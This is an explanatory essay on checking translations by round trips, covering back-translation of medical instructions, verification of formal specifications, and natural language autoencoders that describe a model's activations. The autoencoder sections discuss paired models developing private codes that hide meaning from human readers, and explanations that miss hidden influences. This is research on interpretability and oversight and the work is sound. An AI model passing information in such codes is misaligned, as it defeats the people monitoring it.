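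A back-translation that matches the original can also be misleading. Translation software seriously mistranslated an asylum seeker's *mi jefe*, by which she meant her father, as "my boss". Translating "my boss" back into Spanish would probably have returned her exact words, because *mi jefe* is the usual Spanish for it.

Suppose that software translates 1,000 passages and gets 50 of them wrong. The return leg happens to repair 40% of the wrong ones, so that they come back looking right, and it spoils 5% of the good ones. A reader who notices every difference would get these results:

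| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong translations | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct translations | 48 | 902 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The check catches 60% of the errors, and 38% of its flags are correct. Passing the check lowers the chance that a passage is wrong from 5% to 2.2%, but 20 bad translations still pass for every 1,000 passages checked.

Using a more capable model to translate the text back could make the check worse, because the model may repair errors by guessing what the writer meant. Suppose 50 of 1,000 passages are wrong, and the model spoils only 1% of the good passages but repairs 80% of the wrong ones. The reader gets about 20 flags, and half of them are real, but 40 errors pass. A passage that passes has a 4.1% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% if there were no check. The model that translates the text back should therefore be accurate and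 literal, even where the result reads oddly.

The doctor can get a rough idea of the repair rate without knowing Chinese. She changes "stop" to "keep taking" in her English text, translates the altered sentence into Chinese and back, and checks whether the change is still there. If the sentence comes back with "stop," one of the two translation steps corrected it. This test won't reveal repairs like the *mi jefe* one, which depend on a word with two meanings.

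### Readers who know only one language

The doctor also has to notice the differences and draw the right conclusion from them. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) asked 52 English speakers to put requests from web forms, such as a note to a hotel, into Czech or Estonian. Participants could reword their English until they were satisfied, and native speakers rated the results. Seeing a back-translation raised confidence by 0.6 points on a five-point scale but made no significant difference to the quality of the translations. Across the whole experiment, confidence correlated only weakly with quality (0.14).

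Rewording sometimes helped. One participant wrote "I teach my son English," which came out in Czech as something about an Englishman, and adding "language" fixed it. When participants had back-translation as their only aid, their final wording translated more accurately than their earlier drafts. But it also strayed further from the request on the screen, and the two changes largely cancelled out. The raters may have overstated the straying by marking down any rewording as a change of meaning.

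Those participants were trying to produce a better translation, while *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested how physicians decide whether to use one. Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese saw 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions, with Google's Chinese translations, and said whether they would give each translation to a patient. They first decided without help. Then 35 of them saw a back-translation, and the other 30 saw a label from software that estimates translation quality.

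The quality labels led to better decisions overall when the researchers weighted each decision by the physician's confidence in it. Back-translation was better for catching the most dangerous errors, perhaps because the labels did not reliably reflect clinical risk. Bilingual physicians had judged that nine of the translations carried at least a moderate clinical risk, but the software gave only two of those nine its worst label and rated another two as fully consistent with the English. A general quality score does not necessarily penalize a wrong drug instruction more than a clumsy phrase, but a physician who reads the wrong instruction in English can see the danger.

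Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared back-translation with three other aids. They asked 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbor. Of the 20 translations, 10 were safe and 10 needed a bilingual review first. Participants judged each translation unaided, then again with one of these aids:

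- colored highlights on suspected errors in the Spanish
- a short assessment of the translation by a language model
- a back-translation
- a table of questions about the text, with answers drawn from the original English beside answers drawn from the back-translation

| Aid | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
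| Model's assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Every aid except the highlights led to significantly better decisions than no aid. The difference between the question table and plain back-translation could be due to chance. The table is built on a back-translation, so any advantage would come from directing the reader to particular facts. Participants rated the model's assessment as helpful as the back-translation, although the assessment led them to abandon correct decisions nearly twice as often.

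Even with back-translation, participants were much better at confirming good translations than at spotting bad ones, so real readers will catch fewer errors than the reader in the worked example, who noticed every difference. The errors in this test also came from deliberate changes to human translations, and Google Translate produced the back-translations. When one system translates in both directions, as in the physicians' study, it may be more likely to undo its own mistakes on the way back.

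### Describing a formal statement blind

A programmer who asks an AI system for a formal specification is in the same position as the doctor. The simplest automatic check is to give a model both the request and the specification and ask whether they agree. But having just read the request may bias the model toward judging that the specification matches it, even when it doesn't.

The tool claimcheck, from Amster and colleagues, therefore hides the request from the model that reads the formal text. In one example, a programmer wants a function that removes the front element of an array `a` and returns the rest as `c`. The specification, in the language Dafny, promises this:

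```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

One model gets only the specification and describes it in English, saying that `c` contains all the elements except the last. A second model, the judge, gets this description and the request but not the specification, and points out that the request was to remove the first element. The mistake is a single wrong index in otherwise correctly structured code, which is much easier to spot in English than in Dafny.

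The benchmark for claimcheck has 3,234 pairs of requests and formal texts in Dafny and three proof languages (Lean, Isabelle and Rocq). Amster and colleagues took the faulty pairs from an existing benchmark or made them by damaging correct ones, for example by negating a theorem or replacing "for every" with "there exists." They also made harmless alterations, such as a double negation or an added "and true," to 1,029 of the 1,854 faithful pairs, to keep a model from scoring well just by noticing signs of tampering.

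Each score below is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs that the check accepts and the percentage of faulty pairs that it rejects. A check that accepted every pair would score 50.

| Check | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
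| claimcheck, but the judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The fairest comparison is between the second and last rows, because claimcheck's judge gets the same list. In that comparison, the round trip gains 4.2 to 6.0 points. The judge does worse when it is also given the formal text, rejecting more faithful pairs.

Amster and colleagues also tried showing the request to the model that writes the description. The average score fell by only 0.8 to 3.0 points, but the whole loss came from faulty pairs. The check's rejection rate for those pairs dropped by 6.0 to 8.8 points, as one would expect if the description had started to echo the request. The same could happen when someone asks a chatbot for a translation and then asks it to translate the result back in the same conversation, because the original is still in the model's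 context. The back-translation should start in a new conversation with only the translation.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed errors

Most of claimcheck's advantage comes from accepting more of the faithful pairs. On Lean, it caught fewer of the faulty pairs, 88.4% compared with 95.9% for the single model with the list. The averages in the table imply that it accepted about 87% of the faithful Lean pairs, compared with about 71% for the single model.

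Which check is better for a reader depends on how many flagged statements they can review. Suppose 100 of 1,000 Lean statements are wrong, and both checks perform as they did on the benchmark. The single model flags about 361 statements and misses 4 errors, while claimcheck flags about 202 and misses 12. A reader with time to examine every flag would do better with the single model, despite its lower average score, but one who would give up after 200 flags might prefer claimcheck.

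The choice of judge matters even more. In the results so far, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with its reasoning mode off, scored 55.2 on Lean when it saw both texts and had the list, and the round trip raised its score to 82.2. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge in the study, scored between 92.2 and 95.6 across the four languages with the same information. The round trip changed its scores by less than a point, up in two languages and down in two.

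Amster and colleagues tested these other judges only on the version in which the judge also sees the formal text, which was the weaker version for Sonnet. Hiding the formal text might still help a strong judge, but scores above 95 leave little room for improvement, and the benchmark contains only short, single statements. In Isabelle, 92% of the faulty pairs are plain negations, the easiest kind of error to catch. Long statements with subtle faults would be a more useful test for today's best models.

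### When the round trip loses

An earlier comparison had the opposite result. Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, had people label AI-written Lean versions of problems from China's college entrance exam, then tested both kinds of check with the same model, DeepSeek-V3. The direct judge had higher recall (100% versus 50%) and a higher F1 score (0.85 versus 0.65), while the round trip had higher precision (93% versus 73%).

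The paper doesn't make clear whether these figures count faithful statements or faulty ones, and the practical advice depends on the answer. If they count faulty statements, the round trip missed half of the errors and the direct judge missed none. If they count faithful statements, the round trip rejected half of them, but 93% of the statements it accepted were faithful, compared with 73% for the direct judge. In that case, the round trip is the better choice for someone who most needs to avoid accepting faulty statements, despite its lower F1 score.

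Rejecting good statements would fit what other researchers have seen. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes Monty, a system that turns English statements about Java code into *assertions*, conditions that a program can check as it runs. An early version translated each assertion back into English and had models judge whether the two English texts were equivalent, but the models were too sensitive to differences in phrasing. Monty now has a model match the texts clause by clause, checking that the back-translation includes everything in the original and adds nothing.

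This helped a little. Averaged over their tests, a direct judge had an AUC of 0.622 and a simple round trip 0.610. Matching clauses raised the round trip to 0.618, and adding the method's documentation and other context raised it to 0.659. None of these is a strong check. claimcheck instead tells its models which differences in form to ignore, which may be part of the reason it did better than the round trip in *Mathesis*.

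One of Monty's examples contains an error that comparing the English texts would not reveal, however carefully it was done. The request was that after a program inserts an element into a list, the value at the insertion position will be the inserted element. A candidate assertion was translated back into English as a sentence stating that the element at that position "equals" the inserted one, and the judge gave it a perfect score. But the assertion crashes if the inserted element is `null`, Java's marker for a missing value. Java has more than one way to test equality, and the English word covers them all. Monty found the crash by running the assertion on generated inputs, which is a good reason to run a formal text whenever possible.

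### Letting a solver compare

Comparing two formal texts avoids the problem of phrasing. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) add a third translation to the round trip so that it ends in logic instead of English. They tested it on 227 rules from the Texas traffic and wildlife codes, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 as translators:

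1. The model turns a rule into a logical formula, using a fixed vocabulary for things like vehicles, roads and speeds.
2. In a separate call, it turns the formula back into English without seeing the rule.
3. In another call, it turns that English into a second formula.
4. A program called a solver looks for any situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

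The solver took less than a second per rule, and its result doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Across both models, 258 of 453 attempts passed the first time. When the formulas differed, a model tried to find the earliest faulty step and redid the work from there, followed by another check. After up to three rounds of this, 378 attempts had passed.

A failure here is often weak evidence about the original formula, which is the one the reader wants to use. When Claude diagnosed its own failures on the traffic rules, it blamed the second formula 55% of the time and the original only 25% of the time. Rules with exceptions were a recurring problem because the English could restate an exception as a positive rule, and the second formula then reversed its meaning. One researcher read 11 of the failed cases without seeing the diagnoses and judged 8 of the original formulas faithful and the other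 3 mostly right but wrong in a detail.

The diagnoses aren't very reliable either. The same researcher agreed with Claude about the faulty step in 7 of the 11 cases. On the traffic rules, GPT-5.2 blamed the original formula for 84% of its first-round failures, apparently because it was instructed to check that step first. When it was instructed to consider all the steps together, the figure dropped to 9%.

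Passing is better evidence. The researcher found 13 of 14 passing formulas faithful, and the other was wrong only in a detail. That sample is too small to give an error rate, so Amrollahi and colleagues also used a separate language model to compare each rule with the English from step 2. It classified 15% of the passing cases as unrelated or contradictory, compared with 24% of the failing ones. The figure for passing cases was still 15% after the repairs, so the cases that passed only after repair don't seem to be worse than the original passes. The second model is error-prone on legal text, so some of the 15% are probably false alarms.

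The solver can prove that the two formulas are equivalent, but not that either one matches the original rule. Suppose a rule requires drivers to stop for a school bus except on a divided highway, and the first formula leaves out the exception. The English translated from that formula then leaves it out too, and so does the second formula. The solver correctly reports that the formulas are equivalent, and the rule passes the check. The translations after step 1 never use the original rule, and the model that diagnoses faults receives the rule only if the formulas differ.

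The solver can catch this omission only if the model puts the exception back in a later step, perhaps because such rules usually have one. That repair would hide the error in an ordinary round trip, but here it exposes it. A reader who relies on the formula should therefore also compare the English from step 2 with the rule itself, which would make a missing exception easy to see.

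## Rebuilding neural activations from their explanations

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) makes the same kind of round trip, translating an activation from numbers into English and back. A computer compares the original numbers with the rebuilt ones, so differences in phrasing don't matter. But nobody can check the English against an original they understand, as the doctor could with her discharge instructions, because the original is a list of numbers. Someone who reads an NLA's account of Claude's internal state has only the account, the text Claude was processing, and a score for the rebuilt numbers.

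### How the two models learn

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their NLAs from copies of the model they wanted to study, the *target model*. Each round trip has four steps:

1. The target model reads a text. The researchers record its activation at one layer and one token, and scale it to length 1.
2. The *verbalizer*, a copy of the target model, gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The activation takes the place of one token in that prompt, and the verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs.
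3. The *reconstructor*, a copy of the target model's layers up to the one under study, reads those paragraphs and nothing else. A final calculation turns its own internal state into an estimate of the original activation.
4. The computer measures the squared distance between the estimate and the original.

Training both models reduces the distance between the original activation and its reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the description as input and the original activation as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely.

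Untrained copies can't do this, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and at first writes nonsense. Both models therefore get a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 read cut-off snippets of text and wrote down what a language model must be "thinking about" where each one stopped. The verbalizer then practiced producing these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor practiced the reverse. The researchers admit that their prompt to Claude "deliberately leads the witness." They also invited Claude to include examples from the text. Unlike Claude, the verbalizer can't see the text, so it may have learned to write quotations without knowing the actual words.

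The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h* is an activation, *ĥ* is its reconstruction, *h̄* is the mean activation, and ‖ ‖² is squared distance. The denominator is the error of a system that ignores the description and always returns the mean. If that error averages 0.5 and the NLA's averages 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

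FVE is calculated only from activations and their reconstructions, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the sentences are true. Training rewards any text that brings the reconstruction close to the original activation, whether the text is true, false or gibberish. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from its style keep the descriptions in readable English, but don't make them accurate.

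### What the developers checked

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the two models might develop a *private code*, wording that passes information between them but doesn't mean what it says to a human reader. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. These changes would have broken a code that relied on exact wording or order, but the FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Shortening a description to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered the FVE much more. Both edits remove information, so the researchers didn't count these larger drops as evidence of a code.

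These tests can't rule out every code. If a pair of models used "market" to mean a forest, the French version would contain *marché*, and a reconstructor that reads French could still decode it as a forest.

The researchers also had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check each against the text that the target model had read. False claims were common, and their share stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about the theme were more often correct than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description got the subject right but named a specific chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok," which the passage never mentions.

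They then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns held on average but were noisy for individual texts, so the effect of deleting a claim is only weak evidence of whether that claim is true. Readers can also check whether a claim recurs in the descriptions of neighboring tokens, since recurring claims are more often true.

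The researchers could score only claims about the input in this way, not claims about what the model was planning or believed.

### A high score with almost no true claims

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, tested how well false explanations can score. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had the normal warm start. For the other, they told Claude to write false statements about each text.

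The normal NLA reached an FVE of 0.70 and the other reached 0.68. Claude Opus 4.8 checked their claims on 1,000 new texts and judged 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims plausible, meaning true of the text, compared with 0.7% of the other's. Someone who saw only the FVE scores would have thought the two NLAs were about equally good.

One explanation is that the reconstruction relies mostly on a few true details. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last token matters far more for reconstruction than the others. An NLA that Zhang and Turner trained only on those last paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also carry information. If Claude tends to invent one sort of falsehood about recipes and another about court cases, a reconstructor can learn to tell the two kinds of text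 apart.

In another experiment, every warm-start summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Training removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training for reconstruction is evidently good at removing useless text, but a false sentence that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor.

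Larger models may do better. Zhang and Turner report that for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% about names and other entities and 24% about details. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen NLA, so ranking the three by FVE would have put the most accurate one last.

### Changing one claim at a time

A reader usually wants to know about a particular sentence rather than the average. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) audits the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B by changing one claim at a time. For example, if a description says that a passage concerns a court case in Ohio, the audit might change "Ohio" to "Texas" and run the reconstructor on both versions. If the edited version rebuilds the activation noticeably less well, the reconstruction depended on that claim.

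The edits need checking too. One AI editor made a clean single change only 68.4% of the time, and its oversized edits made the reconstruction appear to depend on about seven times as many claims. Dingeto used a different model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reconstruction depended on 4.2% of 1,517 specific claims at a threshold of 0.02 on that scale, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. So the NLA could have changed almost any single name, place or number in its descriptions without much effect on its score.

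The other 98% of the claims were not necessarily false, since a true claim may make no difference when other words in the description already supply the same information. The test is also insensitive. In a related control, the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dingeto therefore treats the 2% as a lower bound. If the audit missed as much as that control did, the true figure would be about 7.5%, which is still low.

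The score seems to come from the general meaning of the descriptions. Paraphrasing them preserved 89% of the score, while masking their content words left 4%. Shuffling all the words left 37%. This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's shuffling test, which moved whole bullet points and so kept each sentence intact.

Dingeto also fitted *probes*, simple formulas that read one kind of fact directly from an activation. After correction for lucky guesses, the probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time, compared with about 18% for the gist. Much of the detail apparently isn't in the activation at that token in a form simple probes can read. The verbalizer writes specific sentences anyway, so the details it gets wrong are often ones it had little chance of getting right.

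Using activations from more of the model might therefore help. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* presents extensions that let an NLA use several layers and token positions and that reduce the number of false claims it makes.

### Private codes and an independent reconstructor

With real text, it is hard to know what an activation contains. Dingeto therefore trained small models on stories written from templates, in which every detail was a random choice from a short list. In one, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The activation comes from a point before the juggling and the bead, so it can't contain either. An NLA trained in the standard way described the story like this:

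| Detail | Story | Description | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggling | painting | 0.14 |
| Thing found | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The description scored 0.94, but its only true detail hardly affected the reconstruction, while three false details affected it noticeably. Even the word "painting" carried information, although the activation couldn't have contained that activity, because the reconstructor had learned to treat the word as a signal for something else.

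Codes of this kind appeared in all five standard runs, across two sets of stories. To expose them, Dingeto gave the descriptions to an independent reconstructor that had never seen the pair's output. The share of coded details that affected the score fell from between 0.53 and 0.89 with the original reconstructor to between 0.08 and 0.23 with the independent one. The independent reconstructor was no less sensitive to the true details, so the drop was not simply due to it being worse overall. The result held when it learned from descriptions with different sentence frames and a different order of details.

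A reader who can train a second reconstructor this way can check a sentence by comparing how much it affects each reconstructor's output. If the effects differ, the sentence may be working as a code. If it affects neither output, the reader learns only that the reconstruction doesn't support the sentence.

Dingeto's own remedy instead changes the target model, adding components during training that reward it for keeping chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the template stories, the codes disappeared. With Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, a new probe then separated the NLA's true claims about those facts from its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the change.

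The probe also withstood an attack that the reconstruction score did not. The attacker replaced a true word in a description with the false word that lowered the score least. This avoided about 87% of the penalty that a random lie incurs, but the probe still detected the lies with an AUC of 0.95. The remedy protects only facts that someone chose in advance. It also has to be part of the target model's training, so it can't help a person who receives a finished model.

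### Recognizing a conversation without getting its details right

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a reconstruction score can't rule out private codes. The proof comes from research on emergent communication, which studies how agents trained together develop a shared language. If any NLA wrote "mouse" wherever it would have written "rabbit," and the reverse, and its reconstructor swapped the words back before reading, every reconstruction and score would stay the same. But a person reading the explanation of Claude's couplet would think it was going to end with "mouse." The proof covers any consistent relabeling of whole texts. It shows that a high score is no evidence against such codes, but not that training produces them.

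Denamganaï therefore measured what a reader can learn from the text. For each of about 95 real conversations, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as the topic. It also wrote up to eight altered versions with one or two claims changed, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark." An LLM judge then read the NLA's description and chose the account that fit it best.

The judge can rule out some rivals without a useful description, so it repeated the test with descriptions of the wrong conversation. The true account beat a rival 61.5% of the time with the Qwen NLA's descriptions of the right conversation and 56.3% of the time with the wrong ones, counting ties as half. The gain is the share of the gap between the wrong-description score and 100% that the right description closes, (61.5 − 56.3) / (100 − 56.3), or about 12%. The gain was about 25% for an NLA built for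 Gemma-3-12B, another open model. When the judge read the conversation itself, the gain was between 92% and 100%.

The same descriptions were much better for recognizing the conversation. When the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, the judge reading the Qwen descriptions scored 85.7%. A reader can therefore use an NLA to learn roughly what a model was working on, but shouldn't use it to decide between two similar versions of the details.

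Not all of this is due to the verbalizer. A probe that read the Qwen activations directly gained only 17% on the altered accounts, and less than 5% when the true account was reworded. Some details were probably already missing from the activations before the verbalizer started.

Denamganaï looked for private codes in these released NLAs by using reconstructors to match descriptions to candidate accounts. Each reconstructor turned the description and the accounts into activations and picked the account whose activation was closest to the description's. Gemma's reconstructor did as well on Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own did, so there was no sign of a code that mattered for this task. On Gemma's descriptions, the results were mixed. Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12 points more than Qwen's with the original accounts but 18 points less when the true account was reworded, and Denamganaï couldn't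 explain the reversal. Private codes are clearly possible, but so far the evidence for them in NLAs that people actually use is weak, and made-up details are a larger problem.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction would not support the claims readers care about most, even if every claim about the input were correct. They imagine a description saying that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately," and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right activation, so the part about softening bad news could be wrong or missing without changing the score. If that part does improve the score, it does so by moving the reconstruction closer to the original, which it could do even if it were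 false.

They read Anthropic's deletion experiment the same way. The false title of a Korean chronicle helps the reconstructor because it points towards Korean history. If the score measured truth, they argue, it would penalize related and unrelated falsehoods alike. True claims do better on average because a true statement about the text is usually closer to it than a false one. This explanation fits the results well, but the experiment tested only claims about the input, so it can't show how the reconstructor treats claims about the model's reasoning.

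Fraser-Taliente and colleagues defend NLAs as a way of generating hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" in the prompt, as if the model had concluded that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. Once they had those examples, they didn't need every sentence in the descriptions to be true. They also doubt that they would have thought to ask about Russian at that point in the text without the descriptions.

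Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is sound "exactly where it is least needed." Training data can confirm a hypothesis about a language error, but no document records whether a model secretly believed it was being tested. Researchers can still change the situation or edit the activation, and see whether the model behaves as the description predicts. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests can show that a state affects behavior, but argue that they can't show that "belief" is the right word for it. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether the activation before Claude's rhyme represents the animal, the word "rabbit" or the word's sound.

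The defense seems right for investigations that end in a record or an experiment. It doesn't apply when a reviewer quotes a description as evidence in itself, and it gives no reason to be reassured when the descriptions don't mention a problem. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with hints in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and asked the same questions without the hints to find out when a hint had changed the answer. A probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, so a reviewer who searched them for signs of outside influence would have found nothing.

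### Rewarding a better kind of reconstruction

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the score itself rewards the wrong thing. A standard reconstructor has to give a single answer, so some true information doesn't improve its score. If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, the description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, so the description doesn't help the reconstructor choose a direction, and the expected error is the same as with no description.

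The Flow-NLA system also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, and the reconstructor has to separate the noise from the activation. If the true direction is east and the noisy copy lies between east and north, the description "east or west" is now enough to identify east. The verbalizer earns more reward the more its description helps with this, summed over many noise levels. A description that narrows down the possibilities can therefore earn a reward even when it doesn't change the best single guess.

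Lek and colleagues trained standard NLAs and Flow-NLAs for three open models and tested NLAs released by Anthropic. An LLM judge compared each claim with the source text. The table shows the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support.

| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
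| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA also produced fewer contradictions, repetitions and unfinished sentences. Its descriptions were about as useful as the standard ones for answering questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, and for picking the true continuation from ten candidates. They were better for predicting whether Gemma would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, but slightly worse for predicting this for the other two models.

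Even so, most of its claims had no support in the text. The new reward still doesn't compare sentences with the source, and Lek and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee accuracy. Their measure may also undercount support for the claims that make NLAs interesting. A correct report that Claude was planning to write "rabbit" could count as unsupported, because the prompt mentions a carrot but not a rabbit. The percentages are therefore more reliable for invented names and quotations than for claims about a model's plans.

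### Asking an activation a question

An *activation oracle* is a model that takes an activation and a question, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", and answers in English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on many tasks with known answers, including answering questions about a hidden instruction and predicting the words around the activation. The oracles also worked in settings unlike their training and matched or beat other interpretability methods on tests of uncovering hidden behavior.

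An oracle suits a reviewer who already has a question. With an NLA, the reviewer has to wait for an explanation to mention the subject. But an oracle's answer gives researchers no reconstruction to score, because a "yes" contains far too little information to rebuild an activation of several thousand numbers. The evidence for a new answer comes from the oracle's record on questions whose answers researchers already knew.

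That record can be misleading. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Better Activation Oracles* about *text inversion*, in which an oracle infers the content of the input text and answers from that. The answer may be correct, but anyone with the text could have given it, so it reveals nothing about how the model processed the text. They also found that current oracles give fabricated or vague answers. Their improved training made oracles considerably more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

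The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalizers into oracles and found that rewording a question changed scores by up to 10% in either direction. For example, "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" could give different results. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The simple training method and narrow set of questions probably made these faults worse. Still, if a reviewer asks an oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian, "yes" may be only a plausible guess. An NLA explanation that mentions Russian is stronger evidence, because no question suggested it.

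Denamganaï tested an oracle with the altered accounts, giving it only the request "Describe this text." A judge reading its answers for Gemma gained 19%, somewhat less than with the NLA's descriptions. The oracle was reading a layer it hadn't trained on and answering a much vaguer request than it was built for, so a reviewer with a precise question might do better. Before relying on the answer, the reviewer should ask the oracle the same question about activations from texts where they already know the correct answer, including some where it is "no."

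## Using a second translator or a separate judge

In the 1850s a few scholars said they could read Akkadian, the language of ancient Assyria and Babylon, and many educated people doubted it. The scholars claimed that a single cuneiform sign could have six, seven or eight readings. One critic calculated that, if so, the eight signs Edward Hincks read as "Nebuchadnezzar" could be read in 393,216 ways.

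The inventor William Henry Fox Talbot proposed a test of independent translations. He translated a newly copied inscription of about 800 lines and sent his version, sealed, to the Royal Asiatic Society in London, so that the Society could compare it with the official translation Henry Rawlinson was preparing. Edward Hincks and Julius Oppert also took part. The Royal Asiatic Society's *Letter from Edwin Norris to Rev. Edward Hincks, 20 April 1857* concerns the request to keep Talbot's version sealed until Rawlinson had finished, so that neither could influence the other.

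A committee opened the four packets on May 20, 1857, as Smithsonian magazine's *The Mystery of the World’s Oldest Writing System Remained Unsolved* recounts. Hincks and Oppert had run out of time and translated about half the text or less. The translators disagreed over animals, places and many single words. But their translations gave the same account of a king's campaigns, and in one paragraph they named 39 countries identically. The committee declared the decipherment sound.

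If the signs could mean almost anything, four people working apart would have produced four different stories. There are far more ways to mistranslate 800 lines than to translate them correctly, so people working separately would rarely make the same mistakes.

Sealing the translations stopped the four translators from copying, but they had already learned from each other and drew on the same small body of published work. In 1854 a British Museum curator had also sent Rawlinson a 12-page excerpt from Hincks's private notebooks without Hincks's permission, and the committee found the closest agreement between those two men. If both had relied on the same wrong reading of a sign, they would have made the same mistake. The trial was therefore good evidence against the charge of guesswork, but weaker evidence that any particular word was translated correctly.

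### What agreement hides

Suppose two translators each get a share *p* of passages wrong, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one translator's errors reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always fail on the same passages. The chance that both get a given passage wrong is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the overlap in errors expected by chance, and the second is the excess. Dividing their sum by *p* gives *p* + *r*(1 − *p*), the share of one translator's errors that the other also makes. If the two translations match wherever both are wrong, comparing them reveals none of these shared errors.

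Here are the results for 10,000 passages when each translator gets 3% wrong, or 300 passages:

| Correlation | Both wrong | Share of one translator's errors hidden | Error rate where they agree | Disagreements to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3% | 0.1% | 582 |
| 0.2 | 67 | 22% | 0.7% | 466 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 52% | 1.6% | 291 |

Two translators disagree less often when their errors are more correlated. A reader who finds few disagreements may conclude that both translators are good, when they may just make the same mistakes.

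The table assumes that two correct translations always count as agreeing. This is optimistic for prose, where harmless differences in wording cause extra flags. The table also assumes that when both translators are wrong, their errors look alike. If only 60% of these shared errors looked alike, agreement would hide about 31% of one translator's errors at a correlation of 0.5, instead of 52%. This second assumption is pessimistic but often reasonable, because an ambiguous word such as "hold" in the kidney instructions is likely to lead two translators to the same wrong reading.

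### Combining two checks

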